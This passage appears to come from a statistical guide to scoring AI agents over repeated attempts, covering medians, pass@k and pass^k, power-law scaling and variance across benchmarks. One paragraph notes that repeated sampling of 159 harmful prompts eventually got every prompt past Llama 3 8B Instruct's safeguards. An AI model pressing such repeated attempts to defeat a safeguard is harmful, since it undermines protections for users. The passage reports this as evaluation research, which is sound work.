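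Adding a single query to a small category can also change the median sharply. GPT-6.1 Sol always solved two of the four multi-turn payment queries and never solved the other two. Adding a query that it always solved would raise the category's median from 50% to 100%, and adding one that it never solved would lower it to 0%. The mean would only move from 50% to 60% or 40%. This is especially likely in U-shaped distributions because few queries have success rates near the middle, where the median usually falls.

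Averaging the medians of the categories doesn't generally give the median of the whole benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol's medians in the five multi-turn categories are 0%, 50%, 87.5%, 100% and 0%. Their average, weighted by the number of queries in each category, is 37.5%, three times the model's overall median of 12.5%. The same calculation with means gives the overall mean, 42.5%.

A large gap between two models' medians doesn't mean that one model does much better on a typical query. Claude Opus 5.5's multi-turn median is 37.5 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's, but the median of the differences on the 25 individual queries is zero, because Claude Opus 5.5 did better on 12 queries, GPT-6.1 Sol did better on ten, and they tied on three. The mean of the differences is 1.5 points, the same as the difference between the two means.

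With one attempt per query, the median can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. It is 50% only when exactly half the queries succeed. *EmailBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed eight of nine tasks that involved email folders, three of 17 that required coordinating several operations, and two of 12 that changed a calendar. The medians would be 100%, 0% and 0%, which are much less informative than the counts.

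More attempts reduce this problem, but the observed median is still biased. If every query in a large category has a success probability of 30%, a single attempt at each will almost certainly give a median of 0%, while the mean will be close to 30%. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar bias in video-game results. For one algorithm, the expected median with five training runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100, which was more than a third of its average advantage over a competitor. They estimated that reliable comparisons of medians on the 26-game benchmark would take 50 to 100 runs per game, but most papers had used three or five.

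### The median run is not the median query

In a report, "the median over ten runs" is usually the median of ten benchmark scores. Each score is an average over queries, so their median tends to be close to the mean success rate, however skewed success is across queries.

If the observed rates in the ten-query example are the true success probabilities, then in a single run the agent will almost certainly solve queries 9 and 10, will probably solve query 8, and has a small chance of solving each of queries 5, 6 and 7.

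| Score of one run | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 40% or more | 13% |

In nearly nine cases out of ten, the median of ten such scores will be 30%. That is close to the mean of 28.5% but six times the agent's 5% chance of success on the median query. A "median 30%" therefore does not mean that the agent has at least a 30% chance of success on half of the queries.

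The mean is the same whether you average over runs or queries first, as long as every run covers the same queries. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), which uses the same 19 questions in every run, points out that the share of correct answers across all runs equals the average of the runs' scores. The median can depend on the order, so a report has to specify what it took the median of.

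Some evaluators take the median attempt at each query and then average over queries. For pass-or-fail results from three attempts, the median is a majority vote. An agent with a 30% success probability on every query has a 21.6% chance of succeeding at least twice in three attempts, so its expected score would be 21.6% instead of 30%. Scoring by the median therefore makes weak agents look worse and strong agents look better than scoring by the mean.

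### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean leaves out equal numbers of the lowest and highest values. Dropping one query from each end of the ten-query example removes a 0% and a 100%, and the other eight have a mean of 23.1%.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommended it for reinforcement learning as a compromise between the mean, which is sensitive to outliers, and the median, which needs many runs. In their experiments, its confidence intervals were much narrower than the median's.

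A quarter of ten queries is 2.5, so half of query 3 and half of query 8 stay in. This follows *KernelGenBench*, whose definition allows fractions at the boundaries. The calculation is:

(0.5 × 0 + 0 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 0.5 × 70) / 5 = 11%

Half of query 8 contributes 35 of the 55 in the numerator, so rounding the number of queries dropped from each end would make a big difference. Dropping two gives 15%, and dropping three gives 5%.

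Agarwal and colleagues pool the results of all runs on all games before trimming, which doesn't work for pass-or-fail attempts. The ten-query example has 143 failures and 57 successes. Removing the lowest 50 and the highest 50 leaves 93 failures and seven successes, or 7%. For any overall success rate r between 25% and 75%, this method gives 2r − 0.5, so it adds no information to the mean. For agents, the interquartile mean has to be calculated from the success rate of each query.

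Even then, there is little reason to make the trimmed mean the main figure. Trimming makes sense when extreme values are likely to be flukes or to distort the average. A query that the agent fails in 20 out of 20 runs is not a fluke and does not distort the average, and users who need that task will experience those failures.

### Thresholds and the sorted plot

Another way to summarize a category is to report the share of queries above a chosen success rate. In the example, the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time on 20% of the queries and has no successes on 40%. These figures are easy to understand and suit a user who needs a minimum level of reliability.

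Agents with the same average can differ in how often they pass a given threshold. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents speed up 32 scientific programs and scored them by the average share of running time saved. GPT-6.1 Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored 37.9%. GPT-6.1 Terra made 75.0% of the programs at least 1.25 times faster, compared with 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 34.4% at least twice as fast, compared with 25.0% for GPT-6.1 Terra. An evaluator who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can therefore make either agent rank higher.

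Whether a query meets a threshold can also depend on the number of attempts. A query with a true success probability of 90% has a 32% chance of getting fewer than 18 successes in 20 attempts, which would put it below a 90% threshold.

Showing the share above every threshold avoids having to choose one. Agarwal and colleagues call this curve a performance profile. For the ten-query example, it takes these values:

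| Success rate above | 0% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of queries | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

Both summaries can be read from the curve. The median is the success rate at which it falls past 50%, here 5%. The mean is the area under it. The curve is at 60% for rates from 0 to 5%, 40% up to 10%, 30% up to 70%, 20% up to 95% and 10% up to 100%, so the area is:

0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.60 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 28.5%

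A plot of the queries' success rates in sorted order contains the same information with the axes swapped. Either plot clearly shows that the example has a large group of queries with success rates near zero, a gap, and three queries on which the agent does well. But when each query has few attempts, both plots exaggerate how extreme the success rates are.

### What a report should print

A benchmark report should use the mean as the main figure for each category, because it is unbiased with any number of attempts and combines correctly across categories. Alongside the mean, the report should give the number of queries, the number of attempts at each, and an interval, and say whether the interval covers only these queries or a wider population of tasks. The median is also useful if the report calls it "the median query" and there are enough attempts to estimate it.

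The report should also give the success count of every query. For a small category, the counts fit on one line, such as "0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 14, 19, 20 successes out of 20". For a large benchmark, the report can put the full list in a data file and print how many queries had each number of successes, as Wang and colleagues do for their web and game tasks. Readers can calculate from those counts that GPT-6 Astra had a mean success rate of 67.6% and a median of 100% on the web tasks, and a mean of 50.6% and a median of 66.7% on the game tasks.

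If a report has no room for the distribution, the intraclass correlation gives some idea of it. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a standard "evaluation card" that lists this correlation beside the mean and its interval, along with the agent's settings, the number of attempts, the difficulty level and the scoring rules. They ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each question of the GAIA benchmark. On the 53 easiest questions, its mean success rate was 22.7% and the intraclass correlation was 0.561. A Beta distribution with those values has a median of about 4%, so the typical question probably had a success rate far below 22.7%. The 4% is only an estimate, because the real distribution may have a different shape.

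Evaluators should also define categories before seeing the results, because anyone who searches enough small groups will find some with striking averages. *EmailBench* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell from 37.7% on tasks involving one type of service to 14.3% on tasks involving four, but the second figure represents one success in only seven tasks.

A report should include its method for combining categories, because the method can change which model ranks first. Rupawalla gives every task equal weight, which puts Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol on the multi-turn tasks by 44.0% to 42.5%. Giving each of the five categories equal weight would put GPT-6.1 Sol ahead by 43.6% to 38.0%, because loan servicing, GPT-6.1 Sol's weakest large category, would count for 20% of the total instead of 44%. Equal task weights suit a user whose work resembles the benchmark's mix. A bank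 that knows its own mix can use it to weight the category means.

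## Success over several attempts when queries differ

The mean success rate describes a single attempt, but users may give an agent several tries or need it to succeed every time. A programmer can run a coding agent five times and keep a version that passes the tests. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a query succeeds. A bank that gives an agent the same payment task every day needs every attempt to work, so the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A benchmark's pass@k and pass^k are the averages of these probabilities over its queries.

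### One query

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k and all k succeed with probability p^k. For one query, therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 50%, pass@5 is 96.9% and pass^5 is 3.1%. Even with p = 90%, pass^5 is only 59%.

The tester doesn't know p, and using the observed success rate in its place gives a biased "plug-in" estimate. For pass^k, this estimate is too high on average because the curve p^k bends upward, so overestimating p raises the estimate more than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low on average.

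The standard estimators avoid the bias by counting groups of attempts. Milletarì and Kundu credit the one for pass@k to Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They credit the one for pass^k to Yao and colleagues (2024), who introduced the measure with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. With c successes in n attempts, there are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the attempts. C(n − c, k) of these groups contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimates are:

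pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Any k attempts chosen without looking at their outcomes are k independent attempts, so each group has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. The groups overlap, but this doesn't change the expected value of an average, so the estimates are unbiased. Query 5 in the ten-query example had one success in 20 attempts. Five attempts chosen at random include that success a quarter of the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 25%, compared with 22.6% from the plug-in method.

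### Averaging over queries

The tester has to calculate pass@k or pass^k for each query and then average the results. Applying the formulas to the benchmark's mean success rate gives very different numbers. The next table shows both calculations for the ten-query example, whose mean success rate is 28.5%.

| k | pass@k | pass@k from the mean | pass^k | pass^k from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
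| 1 | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 2 | 33.2% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 81.3% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 96.5% | 15.1% | Almost 0% |
| 20 | 60.0% | 99.9% | 10.0% | Almost 0% |

Four of the queries had no successes, so retrying them adds nothing to the estimated chance of at least one success. Using the mean overstates that chance because it assumes the agent has a 28.5% chance on every query, in which case a few retries would solve nearly all of them. Using the mean understates pass^k, because queries 9 and 10 almost always succeed and keep the average pass^k up. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general inequality that, when the success probability varies across queries, pass^k is at least the mean success rate to the power k.

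If each of five attempts is at a new query drawn at random, the chance that all five succeed is the mean success rate to the fifth power, 0.285^5, or 0.2%. A company that wants to know the chance that the agent solves five random support tickets should therefore use the mean, because pass^5 describes five attempts at the same ticket.

### Why average failure falls slowly

On a single query with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k, roughly as e^(−pk) when p is small. With p = 10%, it is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.5% after 50. The average of this chance over a benchmark's queries can fall much more slowly, as the next table shows for three agents that each have a mean success rate of 50%.

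| Attempts | p = 50% on every query | Flat distribution of p | Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% fail | 50% fail | 50% fail |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the failure rate to about a tenth with the flat distribution and to about a third with the U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5). The failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts k, so it is proportional to k^(−a) for some exponent a.

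The exponent is easy to derive when the success probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. The average of (1 − p)^k is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k × p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b) dp = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

The extra factor (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral is another B function. B can be written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, as B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). This gives:

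average failure = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)]

For large k, the second bracket is close to k^(−a), so:

average failure ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × k^(−a)

The exponent depends only on a, which controls how many queries have success probabilities near zero. pass^k falls as k^(−b), by the same argument with success and failure swapped, so it falls slowly when many queries have success probabilities near 100%.

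*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves the result for a much wider class of distributions. If the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like C × p^(a − 1), with a above zero, then for large k:

−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(a) × k^(−a)

Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent a implies that the density has this shape near zero. When failure is rare, −log(pass@k) nearly equals the failure rate, and setting C = 1/B(a, b) recovers the Beta formula.

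After k attempts, the agent has almost certainly solved the queries with p far above 1/k and failed to solve those with p far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly proportional to the share of queries with p below 1/k, which shrinks as k^(−a). *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument precise by substituting z = pk in the integral.

### Coding and mathematics data

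*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* used results from the Pythia family of language models on 128 competition mathematics problems. The average across problems followed a power law in the number of attempts, while the curve for each problem fell exponentially. If the curves for each problem came from the standard estimator, their exponential fall is weaker evidence than it appears, because that estimator uses only the number of successes and gives a nearly exponential curve even when attempts are not independent.

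The same work provides a stronger check through an exception, found when it examined attempts to get 159 harmful prompts past models' safeguards. Failure followed a power law for most models but fell faster than any power law for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Every prompt eventually worked on that model, so it lacked the group of nearly impossible prompts that the theorem requires.

Levi fitted the Beta formula to coding and mathematics results and found a typical exponent of about 0.35. With that exponent, halving the failure rate takes about seven times as many attempts. A model in which attempts at a query are correlated, so that each new attempt adds less than the one before, also fitted the curves well. The shape of an average curve therefore can't show whether it results from differences between queries or from correlated attempts. Differences between queries are the more plausible explanation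 when every attempt starts in a fresh session.

Meir and colleagues show that if the exponent is below 1 and each query is retried until the agent solves it, the expected number of attempts on a random query is infinite, because a few nearly impossible queries use up the budget. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the total number of attempts increases the number of solved queries by only about 27%. They prove that it is better to attempt each unsolved query once, set aside those that succeed, and repeat with the rest.

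### Impossible queries and forecasts

The power law fails if the agent has no chance on some queries. If a share z of the queries has p = 0, pass@k can't exceed 1 − z, and the failure rate levels off at z instead of falling toward zero. Levi allows for this by multiplying his formula by a maximum pass@k. But a tester can't tell from the attempts whether a query has p = 0 or p = 0.01%.

Nguyen's small coding agent solved 45 of 128 queries at least once in eight attempts, so its pass@8 was 35%. The Beta distribution fitted to those results, with a ≈ 0.105 and b ≈ 0.433, matches that figure. So does a model in which half of the queries are impossible and the rest follow Beta(0.39, 0.61).

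| Attempts | pass@k if all queries follow one Beta distribution | pass@k if half the queries are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 35% |
| 100 | 50% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 49% |

Both models also match the mean success rate. They predict that the agent always solves 9.6 and 7.8 queries, and the actual number was 10. Eight attempts are too few to choose between the models, but their forecasts for 10,000 attempts differ by 20 points.

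Better fitting methods reduce the statistical error in such forecasts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* found that the standard methods predict poorly from limited data and that modeling the sampling process more carefully helps. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* estimated exponents with about a tenth of the usual error by fitting the distribution of p instead of the average curve. That test used synthetic data built to follow a power law, so it could not show whether a real curve would keep following one. A forecast far beyond the observed number of attempts still depends on an assumption about queries that the agent has never solved.

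### Retries and reliability on Thinkingbox

On Thinkingbox, the benchmark of 507 business tasks, models can rank differently on the two measures. Li and colleagues made 20 attempts per query, so pass@20 is the share of queries with at least one success, and the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share with 20 successes. They published the plug-in estimate of pass^20 instead, because the unbiased one is zero for any query with a failure and so does little to separate weak models.

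| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20, published | pass^20, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 7.5% |

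A query with 19 successes in 20 attempts adds 0.95^20, or 36% of a query, to the plug-in estimate, which is why most published figures are several points higher than the unbiased estimates. Claude Opus 5's published figure equals its unbiased estimate, so its lead over GPT-6 Astra is about two points when both are measured the same way, not the published 0.6.

Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra have single-attempt success rates within a point of each other, but Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models, while GPT-6 Astra is eleventh. On pass^20, GPT-6 Astra is second and far ahead of Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 is the better choice if someone can check each result and discard the bad ones. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice if the same tasks recur and nobody checks the results.

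It can be difficult to check whether an attempt succeeded. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 81% the agent had changed the database and finished normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error. Someone without the benchmark's hidden checks could easily accept these attempts. In 43% of the failures, the agent left an unwanted extra change, such as a duplicate record. Thinkingbox restores the database before the next attempt, but a real company would have to undo the damage before trying again. Thinkingbox's pass@20 figures therefore overstate what retries would achieve in ordinary use.

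Some of the inconsistency may also come from the simulated customer, which is a language model. Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of its replies, and the models flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory. The rate ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 23.9% with another. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flags and agreed with only about half, so the true rates are probably lower.

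### The same queries, solved more often

Milletarì and Kundu's November 2026 comparison of Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning shows why a report needs more than one of these measures. The model's single-attempt success rate on Thinkingbox rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. But the difference in pass@5 was no longer statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. The improvement in pass^k was more noticeable.

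The formulas help explain this. If training raises p from 40% to 70% on a query, pass@1 rises by 30 points and pass^5 rises from 1% to 17%, while pass@20 stays above 99.9%. Training can raise pass@20 by much only on queries where p is near zero, and the untrained model's pass@20 was already 89.3%, which left little room for improvement.

Milletarì and Kundu interpret the results as greater consistency on queries the model could already solve, but the results for individual queries are mixed. The observed success rate rose on 291 queries, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. The untrained model never solved 54 queries, and the trained model solved 19 of those at least once. Pass@20 hardly changed, so the trained model probably failed every attempt at a similar number of queries that the untrained model had sometimes solved. Many of these changes may be luck, because a model with a small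 chance of solving a query can easily fail all 20 attempts.

Milletarì and Kundu also caution that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what further training can achieve. It measures success over repeated attempts by the current model, and training changes the model.

### Measuring consistency separately

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reliability is separate from capability and should have its own measures. They borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers look at how a system fails as well as how often. Their twelve measures cover consistency between attempts, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety (how harmful the failures are).

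Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over queries of (2r − 1)², where r is the observed success rate. A query scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Each query's score equals 1 − 4r(1 − r), a rescaled form of within-query variance. The ten-query example scores 0.82, mostly because the agent fails consistently. An agent with a 28.5% success rate on every query would score only 0.18.

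Consistent failure can be useful, since a user can learn which tasks not to give the agent. But the consistency measure needs to be reported with the success rate, because an agent that never succeeds scores a perfect 1.

The measure is also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. If the mean success rate is m, outcome consistency can't be below (2m − 1)², so an agent with 95% accuracy scores at least 0.81. Making few attempts also inflates the score. A query with p = 50% has an expected score of 0.2 with five attempts and always scores 1 with one attempt. Comparisons are fair only when agents make the same number of attempts per query.

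In practice, accuracy does not determine how consistent an agent is from run to run. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of an online dashboard, lists 13 agents with outcome consistency between 0.31 and 0.77. An agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69, while one with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50. In *Consistency on GAIA*, also from Princeton, the most consistent of 12 agents scores 0.72 but has the lowest accuracy, 20.0%, and the most accurate, at 74.7%, scores 0.64.

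The dashboard's overall reliability score follows accuracy much more closely. On the airline tasks, the three most accurate agents also have the three highest overall scores. The overall score includes a measure of how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and an agent that is always confident does better on that measure by succeeding more often. Outcome consistency or pass^k is therefore more informative about repeated attempts than the overall score.

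### Whether pass^k rankings are sound

An anonymous 2026 manuscript cited by Milletarì and Kundu is titled "Are agent reliability rankings real?" The question is reasonable because pass^k magnifies errors in the success rate p by a factor of about k × p^(k − 1). For a query with p = 95% and 20 attempts, the standard error is 4.9 points for the success rate but about 20 points for pass^5. Hariri and colleagues similarly object that pass@k often produces unstable rankings when there are few attempts.

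Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased pass^k estimate for one query:

variance = Σᵣ [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

The sum runs from r = 1 to k. The first bracket is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. For a given k, a smaller n makes the groups overlap more, and groups that share attempts tend to have the same outcome, so the variance is larger.

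Averaging over many queries reduces the error enough to clearly separate some models on Thinkingbox. The published 95% intervals for pass^20 are 43% to 52% for Claude Opus 5, 43% to 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% to 35% for GPT-5.4. The first two models are well ahead of the third, but the data don't establish which of the two is better. Lower in the ranking, the order can depend on the estimator. Kimi-K3 ranks above Claude Opus 4.6 on the published plug-in figures (17.6% versus 15.5%), but it solved 68 queries on every attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.

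Small benchmarks rarely support a ranking by pass^k. In the single-turn half of Bank-World, GPT-6.1 Sol solved eight of 25 tasks in all eight attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 solved six. The 95% Wilson intervals for those shares overlap heavily, at 17% to 52% and 11% to 43%.

Comparing two conditions query by query uses the data better. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) labels each query as consistently solved if every attempt succeeds, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the queries whose label changed and tests whether more changed in one direction than the other. The labels are noisy when there are few attempts. A query with a 90% success rate per attempt has a 73% chance of three successes in a row, so its label will differ between two identical three-attempt experiments about 40% of the time.

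## How much the whole score varies, and what more attempts can buy

More attempts at the same queries reduce the error from run-to-run variation but not the error from the choice of queries, which is the larger of the two on many benchmarks. A formula for the two errors shows how much the total would fall with more attempts.

### The variance of a score

Suppose a benchmark has M queries, chosen independently from a wider population of tasks, and the agent makes n independent attempts at each. The observed rate on a query differs from the population mean partly because the query is easier or harder than average, and partly because the agent was lucky or unlucky in its n attempts. The spread of p across queries is the between-query variance. Luck contributes p(1 − p)/n, which averages to the within-query variance divided by n. Luck has an average of zero on easy and hard queries alike, so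 the two contributions are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over M independent queries divides the sum by M:

variance of the score = between / M + within / (M × n)

Statisticians have long used this decomposition. Miller (2024) applied it to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Milletarì and Kundu derive it for agents.

The square root of the whole sum is the standard error for the task-population target. For the fixed-benchmark target, the between term drops out, leaving within/(M × n). With n = 1, the square root of this term is the standard deviation of the score across single runs.

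The two components also constrain each other. As in the shortcut for fitting a Beta distribution, the within-query variance is the mean m minus the average of p², and the between-query variance is the average of p² minus m². Adding them cancels the average of p²:

within + between = m − m² = m(1 − m)

So among benchmarks with the same mean success rate, those whose queries have success probabilities nearer 0 or 1 have less run-to-run variance. The next table shows this for 100 queries with a mean of 50%.

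| Success probabilities | Within | Between | Standard deviation between single runs | Standard error for the task population, one run | The same with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every query | 0.25 | 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 0 |
| Flat distribution | 0.167 | 0.083 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
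| Half always solved, half never | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

In the last row, every run gives the same score, but that score is as uncertain an estimate of performance on the task population as in the first row. Real agents fall between these two rows. On Nguyen's 128 coding queries, for example, all the observed variation between repeats came from the 35 that the agent solved in some runs but not others.

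Miller calculates how much extra attempts reduce the total variance for the flat distribution. Compared with one attempt, two cut it by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the temperature can make runs agree without making the score more accurate. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right on each question is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always picks its more likely answer, so every chance above 1/2 becomes 1 and the rest become 0. The within-query variance falls to 0, but the between-query variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run has the same error as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces it.

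### Three error bars for ten queries

In the ten-query example, the observed rates give an average p(1 − p) of 0.0443. This estimate is slightly too low on average, and multiplying by n/(n − 1), here 20/19, corrects it to 0.0466. Dividing by the 200 attempts and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.5 points for these exact queries.

For the task population, the tester doesn't have to separate the components, because the variance of the ten observed rates, calculated with M − 1 = 9 in the denominator, already estimates between + within/n. That variance is 0.177, so the standard error is √(0.177/10), or 13.3 points.

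Many testers would instead treat the 200 attempts as one sample with a success rate of 28.5%, which gives a standard error of √(0.285 × 0.715/200), or 3.2 percentage points.

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| These exact queries | 1.5 points |
| All 200 attempts pooled | 3.2 points |
| Task population | 13.3 points |

The pooled figure is wrong for both targets. By the identity above, it is the sum of the within and between parts, divided by 200. For the exact queries, the between part should be left out, so the pooled figure is about twice the correct value. For the task population, the between part should be divided by 10 because the agent saw only ten queries, so the pooled figure is about a quarter of the correct value.

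Momeni and colleagues' engineering benchmark shows how large the gap can be in practice. In *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), agents design physical devices, such as optical circuits, and receive a graded score for each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the 16 open-ended tasks in three runs, and its average score had a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs. The 95% interval from resampling the tasks was ±12.3 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 6 points. (With graded scores, m(1 − m) is only an upper limit on the total variance.)

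### Checking the formula against repeated runs

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 31.4% chance of success on all 500 SWE-bench Verified queries, its score would have a standard deviation across runs of √(0.314 × 0.686/500), or 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues ran it ten times in nano-agent and found a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Within-query variance was therefore about (1.0/2.1)², or 23%, of the total variance.

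The standard deviation was below the equal-probability value in all twelve configurations. The implied within-query share ranged from 18% to 93% and averaged 49%. Most of that range may be noise, because each standard deviation is estimated from only ten runs.

Their pass@5 figures allow another check, since these depend on the success counts of individual queries rather than the totals of individual runs. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a mean of 63.5% and a pass@5 of 76.2%. A Beta distribution fitted to those values predicts a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, which matches the observed value. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a mean of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, which predict 1.3 points, and the observed value was 1.5. A much larger observed value would have suggested that something, such as an overloaded server, was affecting many queries in the same run.

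A tester with only three or five runs should estimate run-to-run variance from the per-query counts. Wang (2025) warns in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the standard deviation of a few run scores can be quite inaccurate and that question-level data improve the estimate substantially.

### How much endless repetition could narrow an interval

With one attempt per query, the variance for the task population is (between + within)/M. With unlimited attempts, it falls to between/M. The ratio of the first variance to the second is 1 + within/between, or 1 divided by the intraclass correlation (the between-query share of the total). More attempts per query can therefore narrow a confidence interval by at most a fraction of 1 − √(intraclass correlation).

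Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit on programming exercises from the website LeetCode. They gave 16 models the 100 most recent free problems, with five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts. LeetCode's judge decided whether each Python program passed. They dropped one problem from all models' results because five requests to GPT-4.1 had returned nothing, which left 99 problems and 15,840 attempts. Their summary figures leave out two models whose settings they couldn't control or had changed partway through.

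On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so repetition could remove little variation. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744. Unlimited attempts could narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The table shows five models with the more detailed prompt.

| Model | Mean | Within | Between | Intraclass correlation | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
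|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 | 0.218 | 0.95 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.78 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.039 | 0.077 | 0.66 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.65 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.59 | 23% |

For the median model, unlimited attempts at each problem would narrow the interval by 14 percent, and five attempts would narrow it by about 11 percent. A single attempt at each problem in a set with 34 percent more problems would narrow it as much as unlimited attempts at the original problems.

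Pooling caused the same error here as in the ten-query example. For GPT-4.1's 495 attempts with one prompt, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, but the correct width was 18.2 points for the task population and 4.1 points for these 99 problems. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled interval contained the population mean only 60% to 72% of the time. Using correct intervals for paired comparisons, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking.

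They conclude that the better reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to find out how large the two components are, and that precision is a poor reason. A single run is enough to calculate the task-population interval, because m(1 − m)/M uses only the mean. But one run can't show how much of that variance comes from the attempts, which is needed to calculate the interval for the exact queries and to tell whether more attempts would help. Two or three attempts per problem were enough for a rough answer.

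The limit of 14% applies to these models on these problems. It barely changed between the two prompts, but Zhou and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0.3 where the model allowed it, and they expect more within-query variance at higher temperatures. Repeated attempts would also help more on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty. The problems were the latest ones, not a random sample, so the wider population is hard to define. Some of the measured variation comes from the judge, which can accept a program on one run and reject it on the next for exceeding the time limit.

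Most importantly for agents, each attempt was a single reply with no tools. At the 49% average within-query share in the SWE-bench runs, the limit would be near 29%. On Rupawalla's 25 multi-turn banking tasks, the fitted Beta distributions imply a limit of about 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 66% for Grok 4.7. Those fits are rough, but they show that repetition can help one agent much more than another on the same queries.

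### Does the intraclass correlation measure consistency?

Mustahsan and colleagues treat the intraclass correlation on their evaluation card as a measure of how consistently an agent behaves. They tested agents on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, which come in three levels of difficulty, and on 50 random questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. Most models made 64 attempts at each question, but one slower "deep research" agent made eight. A language model judged the answers, and attempts that ran past two minutes counted as wrong.

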